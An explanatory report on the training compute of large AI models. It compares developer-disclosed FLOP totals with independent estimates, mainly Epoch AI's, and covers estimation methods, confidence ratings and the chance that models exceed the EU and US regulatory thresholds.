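# Developer-disclosed and independently estimated training compute: how far the figures differ, and why

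## What is training compute, and who publishes figures for it?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. Regulators and researchers use it as a measure of scale, since models trained with more computation have generally been more capable and have cost more to build. Some developers publish the number, but the makers of the largest models mostly do not. Outsiders estimate it for those models from available evidence, such as the model's size, the chips used, the cost, test scores and sometimes leaks. Where both an outside estimate and a developer's figure exist, they agree to two digits for some models and differ several-fold for others.

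The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP counts the total operations, while chip makers use FLOP/s for the number of operations a chip can do in a second. The totals are so large that people write them using powers of ten. 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros, and databases often shorten 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.8e25.

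A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. The training program feeds in text as tokens (words or fragments of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and changes the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Each token requires a few operations per parameter, so the total number of operations grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text.

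Developers train models in two phases. Pre-training is the long first pass through bulk data, often trillions of tokens. Post-training covers the later stages that shape how the model behaves and reasons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was first trained to predict the next token on a large body of text, then fine-tuned with human feedback. Pre-training can use far more compute than post-training. One open model of 2026 took roughly 250,000 chip-hours, of which about 235,000 went to pre-training and about 4,000 to post-training, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). Models that learn to reason through long reinforcement learning can use far more compute in post-training. Some published totals include post-training and others don't, which is one reason two correct figures for the same model can differ.

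Four models illustrate the range. Where the developer did not state a total, the figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of training compute figures.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 | developer |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 25 | Epoch AI |
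| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 120 | developer |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 | Epoch AI |

The larger of two language models in *Thomson* (2026) took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, equivalent to about 88,000 hours, or ten years, on a single Nvidia B200 chip. At the same pace, one chip would need about 800 years to train Llama 3.1 405B and 10,000 years to train Grok-3, which is why developers run tens of thousands of chips in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok-3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and if past trends continued, around 30 notable models would exceed that level by the start of 2027.

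The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and state laws in California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. An estimate that is off by a factor of three can therefore put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a third of that would be well below the EU threshold.

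### Five levels of disclosure

How much an outsider has to guess depends on what has reached the public, and from whom.

The most a developer can do is state a total in FLOP, which is called a disclosed figure. *Thomson* calculates its figure by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved for each stage of training, then adding up the stages. Other disclosed figures come without a calculation. For example, Inflection AI gave a figure of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2 in the blog post announcing the model.

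Some developers publish the information needed to calculate training compute but not the total. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek disclosed the hardware, the duration of the final run and the owner of the chips, but gave no FLOP count.

A partial statement narrows down a model's training compute without giving a figure. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from just above the European threshold to the American one, with a best guess of 3.4 × 10²⁵. Comparisons with other models are also partial statements, and the other model's compute may itself be unpublished. Inflection AI, for example, reported that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of the compute of GPT-4, a figure OpenAI had not published.

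Other figures are leaks, which come from unnamed insiders or internal documents and have not been confirmed by the developer. The best-known case is also GPT-4. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a research newsletter on chips and AI, published what it presented as the model's architecture, parameter count, token count and training cost. If accurate, these details include all the inputs needed to calculate training compute, as DeepSeek's do, but OpenAI has not confirmed them.

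For some models, neither the developer nor Epoch AI publishes a figure. OpenAI has given no usable information about the training compute of o3, its 2025 reasoning model. Epoch AI lists o3 without a number, noting only that it probably exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the model it likely grew out of and the hardware OpenAI had. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same kind of entry.

These levels describe single models. The same company can move between them from one release to the next, and several have.

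### How disclosure has changed

Until about 2022, developers treated training compute as an ordinary technical detail. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 includes a table of it, and Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, gives a total of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". One of the report's main results is that OpenAI could predict aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. The charts for this result set GPT-4's compute to 1, so they show only relative amounts.

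Since then the best measure of the trend has been the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scoring of AI companies by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was just under 41, compared with 58 the year before and 37 in 2023. Part of the drop from 58 is because the team rewrote the index for 2025, keeping only nine of the old indicators unchanged and deliberately making several others stricter.

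The companies' compute scores do not depend on that comparison, and they were low, averaging 26% across the nine compute indicators. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, scored 100% and were the only two to disclose the compute of the final training run. DeepSeek scored 44%, and AI21 Labs and Meta scored 22% each. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI got one point each, for naming who supplied their computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero.

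Wan and colleagues also note that the developers of the models with the highest estimated compute reveal the least. IBM, by contrast, put the entire cost of its Granite 3 8B model, including experiments, at $10 million. Wan and colleagues' explanation is roughly that a small developer gives away little by publishing such numbers, while a company that spends billions on data centres may see them as a trade secret. Size does not explain every case, though. AI21 Labs disclosed 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP for the 2024 index but no figure for the 2025 one. Meta stated a total for Llama 3.1 but, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, released no technical report for Llama 4.

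Companies have also become less willing to take part. The index team approached 23 companies for 2025, and seven agreed to submit a report on themselves, compared with 14 the year before.

More recently, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases with downloadable weights, from 17 model families and up to August 2026, against 24 of the index's indicators. Only two releases met the indicator for final-run compute. That count understates what is public, because the indicator requires a method as well as a total. Llama 3.1 failed it because Meta's report states 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP but does not explain how Meta arrived at the number. Developers disclosed the inputs to a compute estimate much more often, with 37 releases giving the size of the training data and 19 giving the type and number of chips. Anyone can count the parameters of a downloadable model,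 so an outsider can roughly estimate the total for most of these releases.

Disclosure of training compute is still declining over time. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, Islam and Zaman recorded ten cases where a newer model lost a compute indicator that its predecessor had met, and six where it gained one. Even OLMo, a family whose developers publish their training code and data, lost credit for final-run compute between its second and third versions, though it gained credit for hardware. DeepSeek's score across all 24 indicators fell from 6 for its first three entries to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in 2026. Some losses may be omissions rather than decisions to hide something, because Islam and Zaman credited older documents only where the newer report explicitly said that they still applied.

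As of 2026, the largest AI developers publish almost nothing about their training compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. It adds that US models "have not directly reported their training compute" in recent years. This describes the largest developers well but is too sweeping, since IBM and Writer are US companies that have reported theirs.

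Some papers still report full totals, including two from this year. *EngGPT2* reports 5.7 × 10²² FLOP and *Thomson* reports 4.6 × 10²³, both in passages that classify the model under the EU's AI Act. These totals are about 175 and 22 times smaller than the Act's threshold for its stricter tier, and *Thomson* explicitly concludes that its models fall outside that tier. Developers this far below the threshold have an incentive to publish their totals that a developer whose model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP does not.

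### The trackers

When developers don't publish a model's training compute, nearly everyone relies on Epoch AI's database. It was started for a study of long-run trends in machine learning and now covers more than 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950. Epoch AI's staff copy training compute from the developer's publication where they can. Otherwise they estimate it from the model's size and data, from hardware and running time, or from benchmark scores, and rate how far off the value may be. An automated weekly search looks for new releases, and major models should normally be in the database within two weeks. Coverage is still far from complete, as Epoch AI counted 70 notable new base models for 2023 and had a compute value for 44 of them.

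Other well-known sources of compute figures mostly reuse Epoch AI's numbers. Stanford's AI Index took its charts of training compute from a snapshot of Epoch AI's database on 12 February 2026. Our World in Data, a widely used publisher of charts on global trends, plots the same data. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) fitted their forecast of how many models will cross the legal thresholds to Epoch AI's list of notable models. When a newspaper, the AI Index and a policy paper all give the same figure for a closed model, they are usually repeating one estimate, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is right.

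### The signed ratio

To measure how far an estimate is off, divide it by the comparison figure, which is the developer's own number where one exists. The result is the signed ratio. Above 1 the estimate is high, below 1 it is low. Two examples come from a test in which Epoch AI set aside the known compute of several models and inferred it again from their benchmark scores:

- DeepSeek-V2: 4.6 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.0 × 10²⁴ = 4.6, so the estimate is high.
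- Llama 3 405B: 2.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.8 × 10²⁵ = 0.68, so the estimate is low.

The more common phrase, "within a factor of", doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether outside estimates tend to run high. An ordinary average of the ratios can also mislead. If one estimate is double the true value and another is half of it, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average of 1.25 wrongly suggests that the estimates run high. The geometric mean (multiply the two ratios and take the square root) is 1, which correctly indicates no overall lean.

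A ratio is also useful only if its two figures were obtained separately. Epoch AI's entry for Inflection-2 is the number from the developer's announcement, so its signed ratio is 1 by construction and can't be used to judge how accurately Epoch AI estimates.

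## How do outside trackers arrive at their figures?

Whether an outside figure can test a developer's figure depends on how the outsider got it. According to *Estimation*, part of the documentation for Epoch AI's database, the staff prefer a stated total, then a count of operations, then a calculation from the chips and their running time, and use test scores only as a last resort. Epoch AI's notes on individual models show another method, which starts from the cost of training.

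Trackers need to check what a published figure counts as one operation before copying it. Modern chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction, and some authors count that as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, because chip makers usually do so when they state peak speeds. A tracker that copied a figure based on the first method without doubling it would record half the true total.

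### Counting operations

A language model consists mostly of layers in which every input number connects to every output number, with one parameter for each connection. To process a token, the chip multiplies the input at each connection by that connection's parameter and adds the result to a running total, so each parameter requires two operations. A layer with N inputs and M outputs has N × M parameters and needs about 2 × N × M operations per token. The whole calculation, from token to prediction, is called the forward pass.

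Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. For every layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. (The layer before needs the second result for its own calculation.) Each of these costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass, and the two together cost three times as much. Two operations times three gives six per parameter per token:

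training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The token count covers every token the model processes in training, so text it processes twice counts twice. For DeepSeek LLM 67B, with 67 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, Epoch AI gets 6 × 67 billion × 2 trillion = 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

The six is an approximation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which builds on a 2018 OpenAI analysis, explains where it comes from and where it fails. The backward pass takes fewer operations for the first layer, because there is no earlier layer to pass results to. Developers usually update the parameters only once per large batch of text, so this adds few operations. Word embeddings, the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers, contain parameters but need no arithmetic, because the program only looks up a row. Attention layers,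 which relate each token to the others in the text, need some extra operations that the formula leaves out, and their number grows with the length of the text.

The short formula can overestimate compute for a small model. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design used in today's language models, describes a model with 213 million parameters. Epoch AI adds up the operations in each layer and gets 3.1 × 10⁸ per token for the forward pass. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens, so the total with the backward pass included is 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The short formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 1.4 times as much, mainly because 62 million of the parameters are in embedding tables. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, these tables are a very small share of the total and the error mostly disappears.

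Mixture-of-experts models need a bigger correction. Many of their parameters are divided into groups, called experts, and the model uses only a few groups for each token. The formula counts only the parameters used for a token, called active parameters, so it becomes 6 × active parameters × tokens. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 10.2 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 236 billion would give 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is 11 times too high and above the European threshold.

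Operation counting needs two numbers from the developer, parameters and tokens. Outsiders can check the parameter count if the model is available to download, but they have no comparable way to check the token count. If either number is missing or vague, they have to guess, and any error in the guess carries through to the total. Developers sometimes say only that they used "trillions" of data points, which Epoch AI's *AI models* notes is consistent with a wide range of values. For GLM-4, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI put the training data at about ten trillion tokens but gave no parameter count. Epoch AI's staff used an outside guess of 200 billion parameters, for which they found no source, and arrived at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 160 billion parameters, the estimate would have fallen below the European threshold.

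### Chips, time and utilization

The hardware-time method is the same multiplication that *Thomson* uses for its own total:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

The chip maker's data sheet lists the peak speed. Utilization is the share of that speed the training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and developers can't divide the work perfectly among thousands of chips.

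Epoch AI's standard example is ImageGPT, a 2020 model that completes pictures pixel by pixel. OpenAI reported in its blog post *Image GPT* that training one version took "roughly 2500 V100-days". A V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day, so the figure accounts for the type of chip, the number of chips and the time.

Epoch AI had to supply the rest. Chips run faster when they store numbers with fewer digits, and OpenAI's post doesn't mention the number format. Epoch AI assumed the 16-bit format that a large company would probably have used in 2020, in which a V100 can reach 125 teraFLOP/s (125 trillion operations per second). For utilization it would normally have assumed 30% to 40%. It chose 30%, because a V100 only reaches that peak if the model's layers suit the chip's specialised circuits. The calculation is then:

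2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

With 40% utilization the result would be 1.1 × 10²², so that assumption makes a modest difference here. The number format can matter more. For MedBERT, another model in the database, the developers reported a week of training on one V100 but didn't give the format or say whether they used the specialised circuits. Epoch AI estimates that this missing information alone could change the result by a factor of four.

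The right value for utilization is hard to determine. Sevilla and colleagues measured 30% to 75% in their own tests on single chips. Researchers from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft had reached 43% to 52% when training language models on many chips, but they were trying to maximize utilization. Google had reported 56.5% for its LaMDA model, while another analysis put GPT-3 at 25%. Sevilla and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, but said they were uncertain which rate was best.

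Epoch AI's current documentation gives 30% to 50% of peak hardware performance as typical for large runs. Its 2022 recommendation now looks low for language models. Nvidia reported 41–42% for Nemotron-4 340B, and Meta's largest Llama 3 runs achieved 38–41%. Assuming 30% for runs like these would give an estimate 0.7 to 0.8 times the actual compute.

Epoch AI prefers counting when both methods are possible, mainly because a hardware estimate nearly always needs an assumption about how well the chips performed. Counting needs no such assumption once the developer has published parameters and tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, which describes the fields of the database, only 63 of 3,731 models have a value for utilization, here meaning the share of peak speed that goes into useful training. The other inputs to a hardware estimate are also scarce. The database has a parameter count for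 2,377 models, but the number of chips for only 860 and the training time for 558.

Sevilla and colleagues recommended making both calculations where possible, as a check. They did so for a few models and found that the two results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. This comparison is useful, but it covers only models whose developers published enough for both calculations, so it gives little idea of the error when a tracker has to guess the number of chips or the length of the run. For GPT-4, Epoch AI worked from second-hand reports of both, and its 90% range runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a more than fivefold spread.

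Epoch AI doesn't always follow its own order of preference. For Llama 3 70B, Meta published the number of tokens (15 trillion) and the chip time (6.4 million hours on Nvidia H100s). Counting operations gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The hardware-time method gives 9.8 × 10²⁴, using a utilization of 43% that Epoch AI guessed from Meta's figures for a larger model. Epoch AI recorded the geometric mean of the two, 7.9 × 10²⁴, rather than the count. If the count is right, either the chips ran at only about 28% of peak speed or some of the 6.4 million hours went to work the count doesn't cover. Meta's figures aren't enough to tell which.

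### From cost to compute

If a developer reveals a budget but not its hardware, a tracker can convert the money into chip-hours and then apply the hardware-time method. Epoch AI did this for Mistral Large, released by the French company Mistral in February 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had told the Wall Street Journal that the model cost around $20 million to train, as reported in Axios' *How Mistral became French for AI* (2024). Epoch AI's notes give the sum as under €20 million and use €20 million in the calculation:

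€20 million ÷ €1.9 per H100-hour ≈ 10.5 million H100-hours

10.5 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Only one number here, the cost, comes from Mistral. The price of €1.9 an hour is what Scaleway, a French cloud provider, charged for an H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. Epoch AI took that price from a post on X by the AI entrepreneur Emad Mostaque, who assumed that Mistral had rented H100s from Scaleway. The 16-bit number format and the 30% utilization are also assumptions.

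The estimate is only 12% above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the other assumptions are right but Mistral spent less than about €18 million, which "under €20 million" allows, the model falls below the threshold. If utilization was 40%, the total rises to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

It is also unclear what the €20 million paid for. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which draws on Epoch AI's database, found that cloud rental prices give costs about twice as high as spreading the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life. If Mensch's figure was closer to the cost of owning the chips, the money would have bought about twice as much computation as at rental prices. If it included salaries, the money would have bought less, since hardware made up only 47–65% of the cost of developing a model in the same study once staff pay was included.

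Epoch AI also uses rental prices in the opposite direction, to convert compute into cost. It estimated that xAI trained Grok 4 with 246 million H100-hours, multiplied this by a price of about $2 an hour, and got a cost of $490 million. Converting the $490 million back into compute would therefore only reproduce Epoch AI's own estimate of the chip-hours. Epoch AI notes that this estimate relies largely on public statements from xAI that are often vague.

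For models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, where there wasn't enough information for any of these calculations, Epoch AI estimated compute by comparing their test scores with those of models whose compute is known. It considers this more speculative than calculating from training details.

The routes differ in how much they take from the developer and how much the tracker has to add:

| Route | From the developer | From the tracker | Example |
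|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | the total | nothing | Inflection-2 |
| Operation counting | parameters (active ones for mixture-of-experts models), tokens | six operations per parameter per token | DeepSeek LLM 67B |
| Hardware-time | type of chip, number of chips, time | usually utilization, often the number format | ImageGPT |
| Cost | a sum of money | type of chip, price, number format, utilization | Mistral Large |
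| Test scores | sometimes the scores | the relationship between scores and compute in other models | Gemini 1.5 Pro |

### When agreement is evidence

Trackers can test a developer's arithmetic by recomputing the total from other figures it disclosed, but not by copying the total, as with Inflection-2. Meta states 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, and 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens gives the same total. This calculation would have exposed a misplaced power of ten, or a total that counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation, but it can't show that Meta really trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta gave no method, but agreement to two digits suggests that it used the same formula. If so, the match shows only that Meta and the tracker did the same multiplication.

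Two estimates of a model's training compute are sometimes less independent than they look. For Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Epoch AI first calculated 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's 340 billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens. It then made an alternative estimate from the hardware. Nvidia had published the number of chips (6,144) and their utilization, but not the training time. Epoch AI calculated that a run of 9 trillion tokens would take 89 days, since each batch of 9.4 million tokens took 8 seconds. The hardware estimate was 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI's staff noted how close the two were, but both depend on the same token count.

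But this kind of utilization is calculated by counting the useful operations and dividing by the number the chips could have done at peak speed. Applying the six-operations rule to one batch gives 40% of peak speed for Nvidia's 6,144 chips, close to the 41–42% that Nvidia reported. The two estimates therefore agreed mostly because both rely on the same kind of operation count. If Nvidia had overstated the number of tokens, both estimates would have risen and still agreed.

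Only an estimate built from other evidence tests a developer's claim itself. Epoch AI estimated Llama 3 405B's compute from test scores, without using Meta's token count or chip-hours, so its result could have contradicted Meta's. The signed ratio of 0.68 isn't a serious contradiction, given how rough the method is. This method could reveal a tenfold misstatement of compute, but not a figure that was off by half.

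Tests of this kind are also rare, because trackers mostly estimate compute for models whose developers haven't published a total. Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large uses little information from Mistral, but Mistral has given no FLOP figure to compare it with.

Epoch AI's database has a field, "Training compute estimation method", that records how Epoch AI obtained a model's compute figure. The field is filled in for 1,449 models, and for Llama 2 70B the entry is "Hardware, Operation counting". Researchers who study how test scores rise with compute can use the field to exclude models whose compute Epoch AI inferred from test scores, since including them would make the argument circular.

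A second field holds free-text notes that show the calculation. For Llama 2 70B, the notes give Meta's chip-hours, the 40% utilization that Epoch AI used, and two results: 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from the hardware method and 8.4 × 10²³ from counting operations. The recorded value, 8.1 × 10²³, is again the average of the two.

In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI describes the value for Llama 3.1 405B as an estimate from parameter count and dataset size. In the notes to its benchmark results, it marks the same value as "Stated in paper" and adds the multiplication as a second source. Someone who saw only the list could mistake Epoch AI's number for a separate calculation that confirms Meta's.

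## What do the trackers' confidence ratings mean?

Readers can judge how far to trust an estimate from Epoch AI's notes on the model, but most models in its database also have a one-word confidence rating. According to Epoch AI, each rating represents a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. A Confident value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a Likely value within a factor of 10 and a Speculative value within a factor of about 31. The factors increase in equal steps of half a power of ten.

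| Rating | 90% interval | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6.0 × 10²⁵ | all inputs published, or only utilization assumed |
| Likely | within 10× | 2.0 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁶ | MedBERT, with the number format unknown |
| Speculative | within 31× | 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ | GPT-4, with second-hand reports of chips and time |

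In its answers for general readers, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes Confident records as "accurate within a factor of 3x" and leaves out the 90% figure. A reader who sees only that page would take the factor of 3 as a guarantee, although Epoch AI's own definition allows one value in ten to fall outside it. Epoch AI's graphs mark Speculative models with a small question mark.

### How Epoch AI assigns a rating

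Epoch AI's staff rate an estimate by how far off their assumptions could be. If the developer published all the inputs to the calculation, the rating is Confident. Utilization is usually between 30% and 50% for language models, so a guess within that range can't change the result by a factor of 3, and the estimate stays Confident. Epoch AI gives MedBERT as an example of a Likely estimate because the missing details could change the result by a factor of 4. Estimates that rely almost entirely on plausible ranges for unpublished numbers are usually Speculative.

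The ratings are therefore too coarse to distinguish an estimate that could be off by a factor of 4 from one that could be off by a factor of 10.

A single rating covers training compute, parameters and the size of the training data, and describes whichever of the three is least certain. Epoch AI notes that this is typically compute. When it isn't, the compute figure is more certain than the rating suggests, for example if a developer published its total compute but was vague about its data.

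Staff ignore blank fields when they choose a rating, so a model can be Confident without having a compute figure at all. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, counted the ratings of 897 notable models in Epoch AI's database:

| Rating | Models | Models with a compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 234 | 166 |
| Likely | 103 | 77 |
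| Speculative | 69 | 51 |
| Unknown | 491 | 157 |

Of the 234 models rated Confident, 68 had no compute figure, so their rating describes only their parameters or data. About a third of all the compute figures (157 of 451) belonged to models without any of the three ratings. Someone who kept only the Confident and Likely models would lose these 157 figures, which nobody had judged unreliable, along with the Speculative ones.

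Epoch AI's confidence rating doesn't cover the number of chips or the training time, and OpenAI has published neither for GPT-4. Morand and colleagues took both figures from Epoch AI's data, which gave 57 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, and calculated that training emitted the equivalent of about 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### From descriptions to numbers

The three words are older than the intervals. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, which documented the database until 2024, defined them by how staff had made the estimate:

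- Confident: the developer or another relevant source had reported all the inputs, and staff made no significant assumptions.
- Likely: staff had assumed some inputs, but most of the key information was available and they could easily compare the result with similar models.
- Speculative: the estimate used several assumptions that could be wrong.

Two more labels described the state of the record rather than the size of the error. "Unverified" marked new entries that the database manager hadn't reviewed, and "Wrong" marked entries with a known mistake that hadn't yet been corrected. Epoch AI left both kinds out of its list of notable models.

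The ratings became 90% intervals on 19 June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. This changed what they measure, since the number of assumptions is a poor guide to the size of the error. Four assumptions that are each accurate to within a factor of 1.5 can't put the result off by much more than a factor of 5, even if all four err in the same direction. A single wrong assumption can cause a larger error, such as the 11-fold error from treating all of DeepSeek-Coder-V2's parameters as active.

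Epoch AI recorded the new definition in the changelog but not whether staff re-rated older models. If they didn't, many ratings in the database date from the old definitions, and Epoch AI attached the factors of 3, 10 and 31 to them afterwards.

### Doubt about the sum, not the source

When a developer has published the figures itself, Epoch AI rates them Confident because "there is little room for error". That is true of copying a number, but the rating doesn't allow for the possibility that the developer may have made a mistake, rounded generously or left out part of the training.

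The training compute figure for Llama 2 70B is rated Confident, and the evidence for it is good. Meta published the model's chip-hours, parameters and tokens, and Epoch AI's two calculations differ by only 9%. Under the same rules, a total that a company states in one line of a blog post, as Inflection AI did for Inflection-2, is also rated Confident, even though outsiders can't check it as they can Meta's arithmetic.

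Epoch AI's confidence ratings don't assess whether developers report their figures honestly, which would be hard to judge for every company in the database. A Confident rating means only that Epoch AI added little uncertainty of its own, so it is no reason to believe a developer's figure.

### Labels that don't match the estimates

Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, but the 90% range it calculated for the model is narrow enough for a Confident rating. That range, from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is within a factor of 2.6 of the recorded value of 2.1 × 10²⁵ at both ends. The Speculative rating's factor of 31 either way would give a range from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. GPT-4 could then have taken less compute than Google's PaLM, which came out a year earlier, or more than Grok-3, and both possibilities fall outside the range Epoch AI calculated.

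Epoch AI's documentation attributes the rating to the compute estimate, rather than to GPT-4's parameters or data, which OpenAI also hasn't published. Staff probably rated the kind of evidence, which was second-hand, and calculated the range separately.

A third description of GPT-4 appears in the list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, where Epoch AI calls the estimate "Low-precision". The list uses its own labels, which have no error factors attached. Nine models are High-precision, 14 are Low-precision and 10 are Speculative. Speculative here usually means that Epoch AI has no estimate, since 8 of the 10 have no figure.

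High-precision estimates don't always have better evidence than Low-precision ones. Grok-3 is rated High-precision, although its figure relies partly on statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. Llama 4 Behemoth has the same rating, even though Meta was still training it when Epoch AI made the estimate, which it called preliminary. GLM-4 is also rated High-precision, but Epoch AI found no source for its parameter count. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is rated Low-precision, although its range is only about a factor of 3 on each side. The label seems to depend mostly on whether staff had specific numbers to multiply, and less on where those numbers came from.

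For a single important model, then, the notes and any range Epoch AI has calculated are a better guide than the label.

### How likely is a model to be over a threshold?

Readers can convert the ratings into a rough probability that a model is above a legal threshold. For example, a model estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European threshold, is below the threshold only if the estimate is more than double the true figure.

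Epoch AI gives only the interval, so the calculation needs an assumption about how errors are spread within it. The usual assumption is that errors are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. An estimate is then as likely to be 2 times too high as 2 times too low, and large errors are rarer than small ones.

On a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the middle. For a Confident estimate, an error of a factor of 3 is therefore 1.645 standard deviations. A factor of 2 is less, in proportion to the logarithms:

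1.645 × log 2 ÷ log 3 = 1.04 standard deviations

About 85% of a bell curve lies above a point 1.04 standard deviations below the middle, so the chance that the model exceeds the threshold is about 85%. For a Likely estimate, log 10 replaces log 3 and the chance drops to 69%. For a Speculative one it is 63%. The same calculation for other estimates gives:

| Estimate (FLOP) | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
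|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 99% | 87% | 78% |
| 1 × 10²⁶ | over 99.9% | 95% | 86% |

A Speculative estimate is weak evidence of whether a model is above a compute threshold. The chance that the model is above the threshold rises only from 37% when the estimate is half the threshold to 63% when it is twice the threshold. Even when the estimate is ten times the threshold, about one model in seven would be below it.

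GPT-4's Speculative rating implies a 64% chance that it exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while the range Epoch AI calculated implies about 90%. Grok-3's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is far above the European threshold but closer to the American ones, which are at 10²⁶. The probability that Grok-3 exceeds the American thresholds is 99% if the estimate's uncertainty is a factor of 3, and 86% if it is a factor of 10.

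These percentages are probably a little high. Small models greatly outnumber large ones, so a model estimated to be just above the threshold is more likely to be a smaller one that Epoch AI overestimated than a larger one that it underestimated. Other evidence, such as how many chips the developer owned, can raise or lower the chance.

### Thirty-three models, and 22 that might be

Epoch AI's list contains 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It also found 22 models that it thinks fall below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. For some of these, the interval around its estimate includes the threshold. For others, it had too little information to make an estimate but suspected the model was large because of its leaderboard ranking and its developer's resources. The count of 33 dates from around June 2025, when Epoch AI reported finding more than 30 models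 of that scale.

The 33 models aren't certain to be over the 10²⁵ threshold either. Epoch AI has a figure for 25 of them, and 13 of those figures are below 3 × 10²⁵, so an overestimate by a factor of 3 would put the model under the threshold. Six are at 1.2 × 10²⁵ or less. A model with an estimate that close has between a 50% and about a 60% chance of being over the threshold, even if the estimate is rated Confident. One of the six is Inflection-2, whose published total of 1.0 × 10²⁵ equals the threshold.

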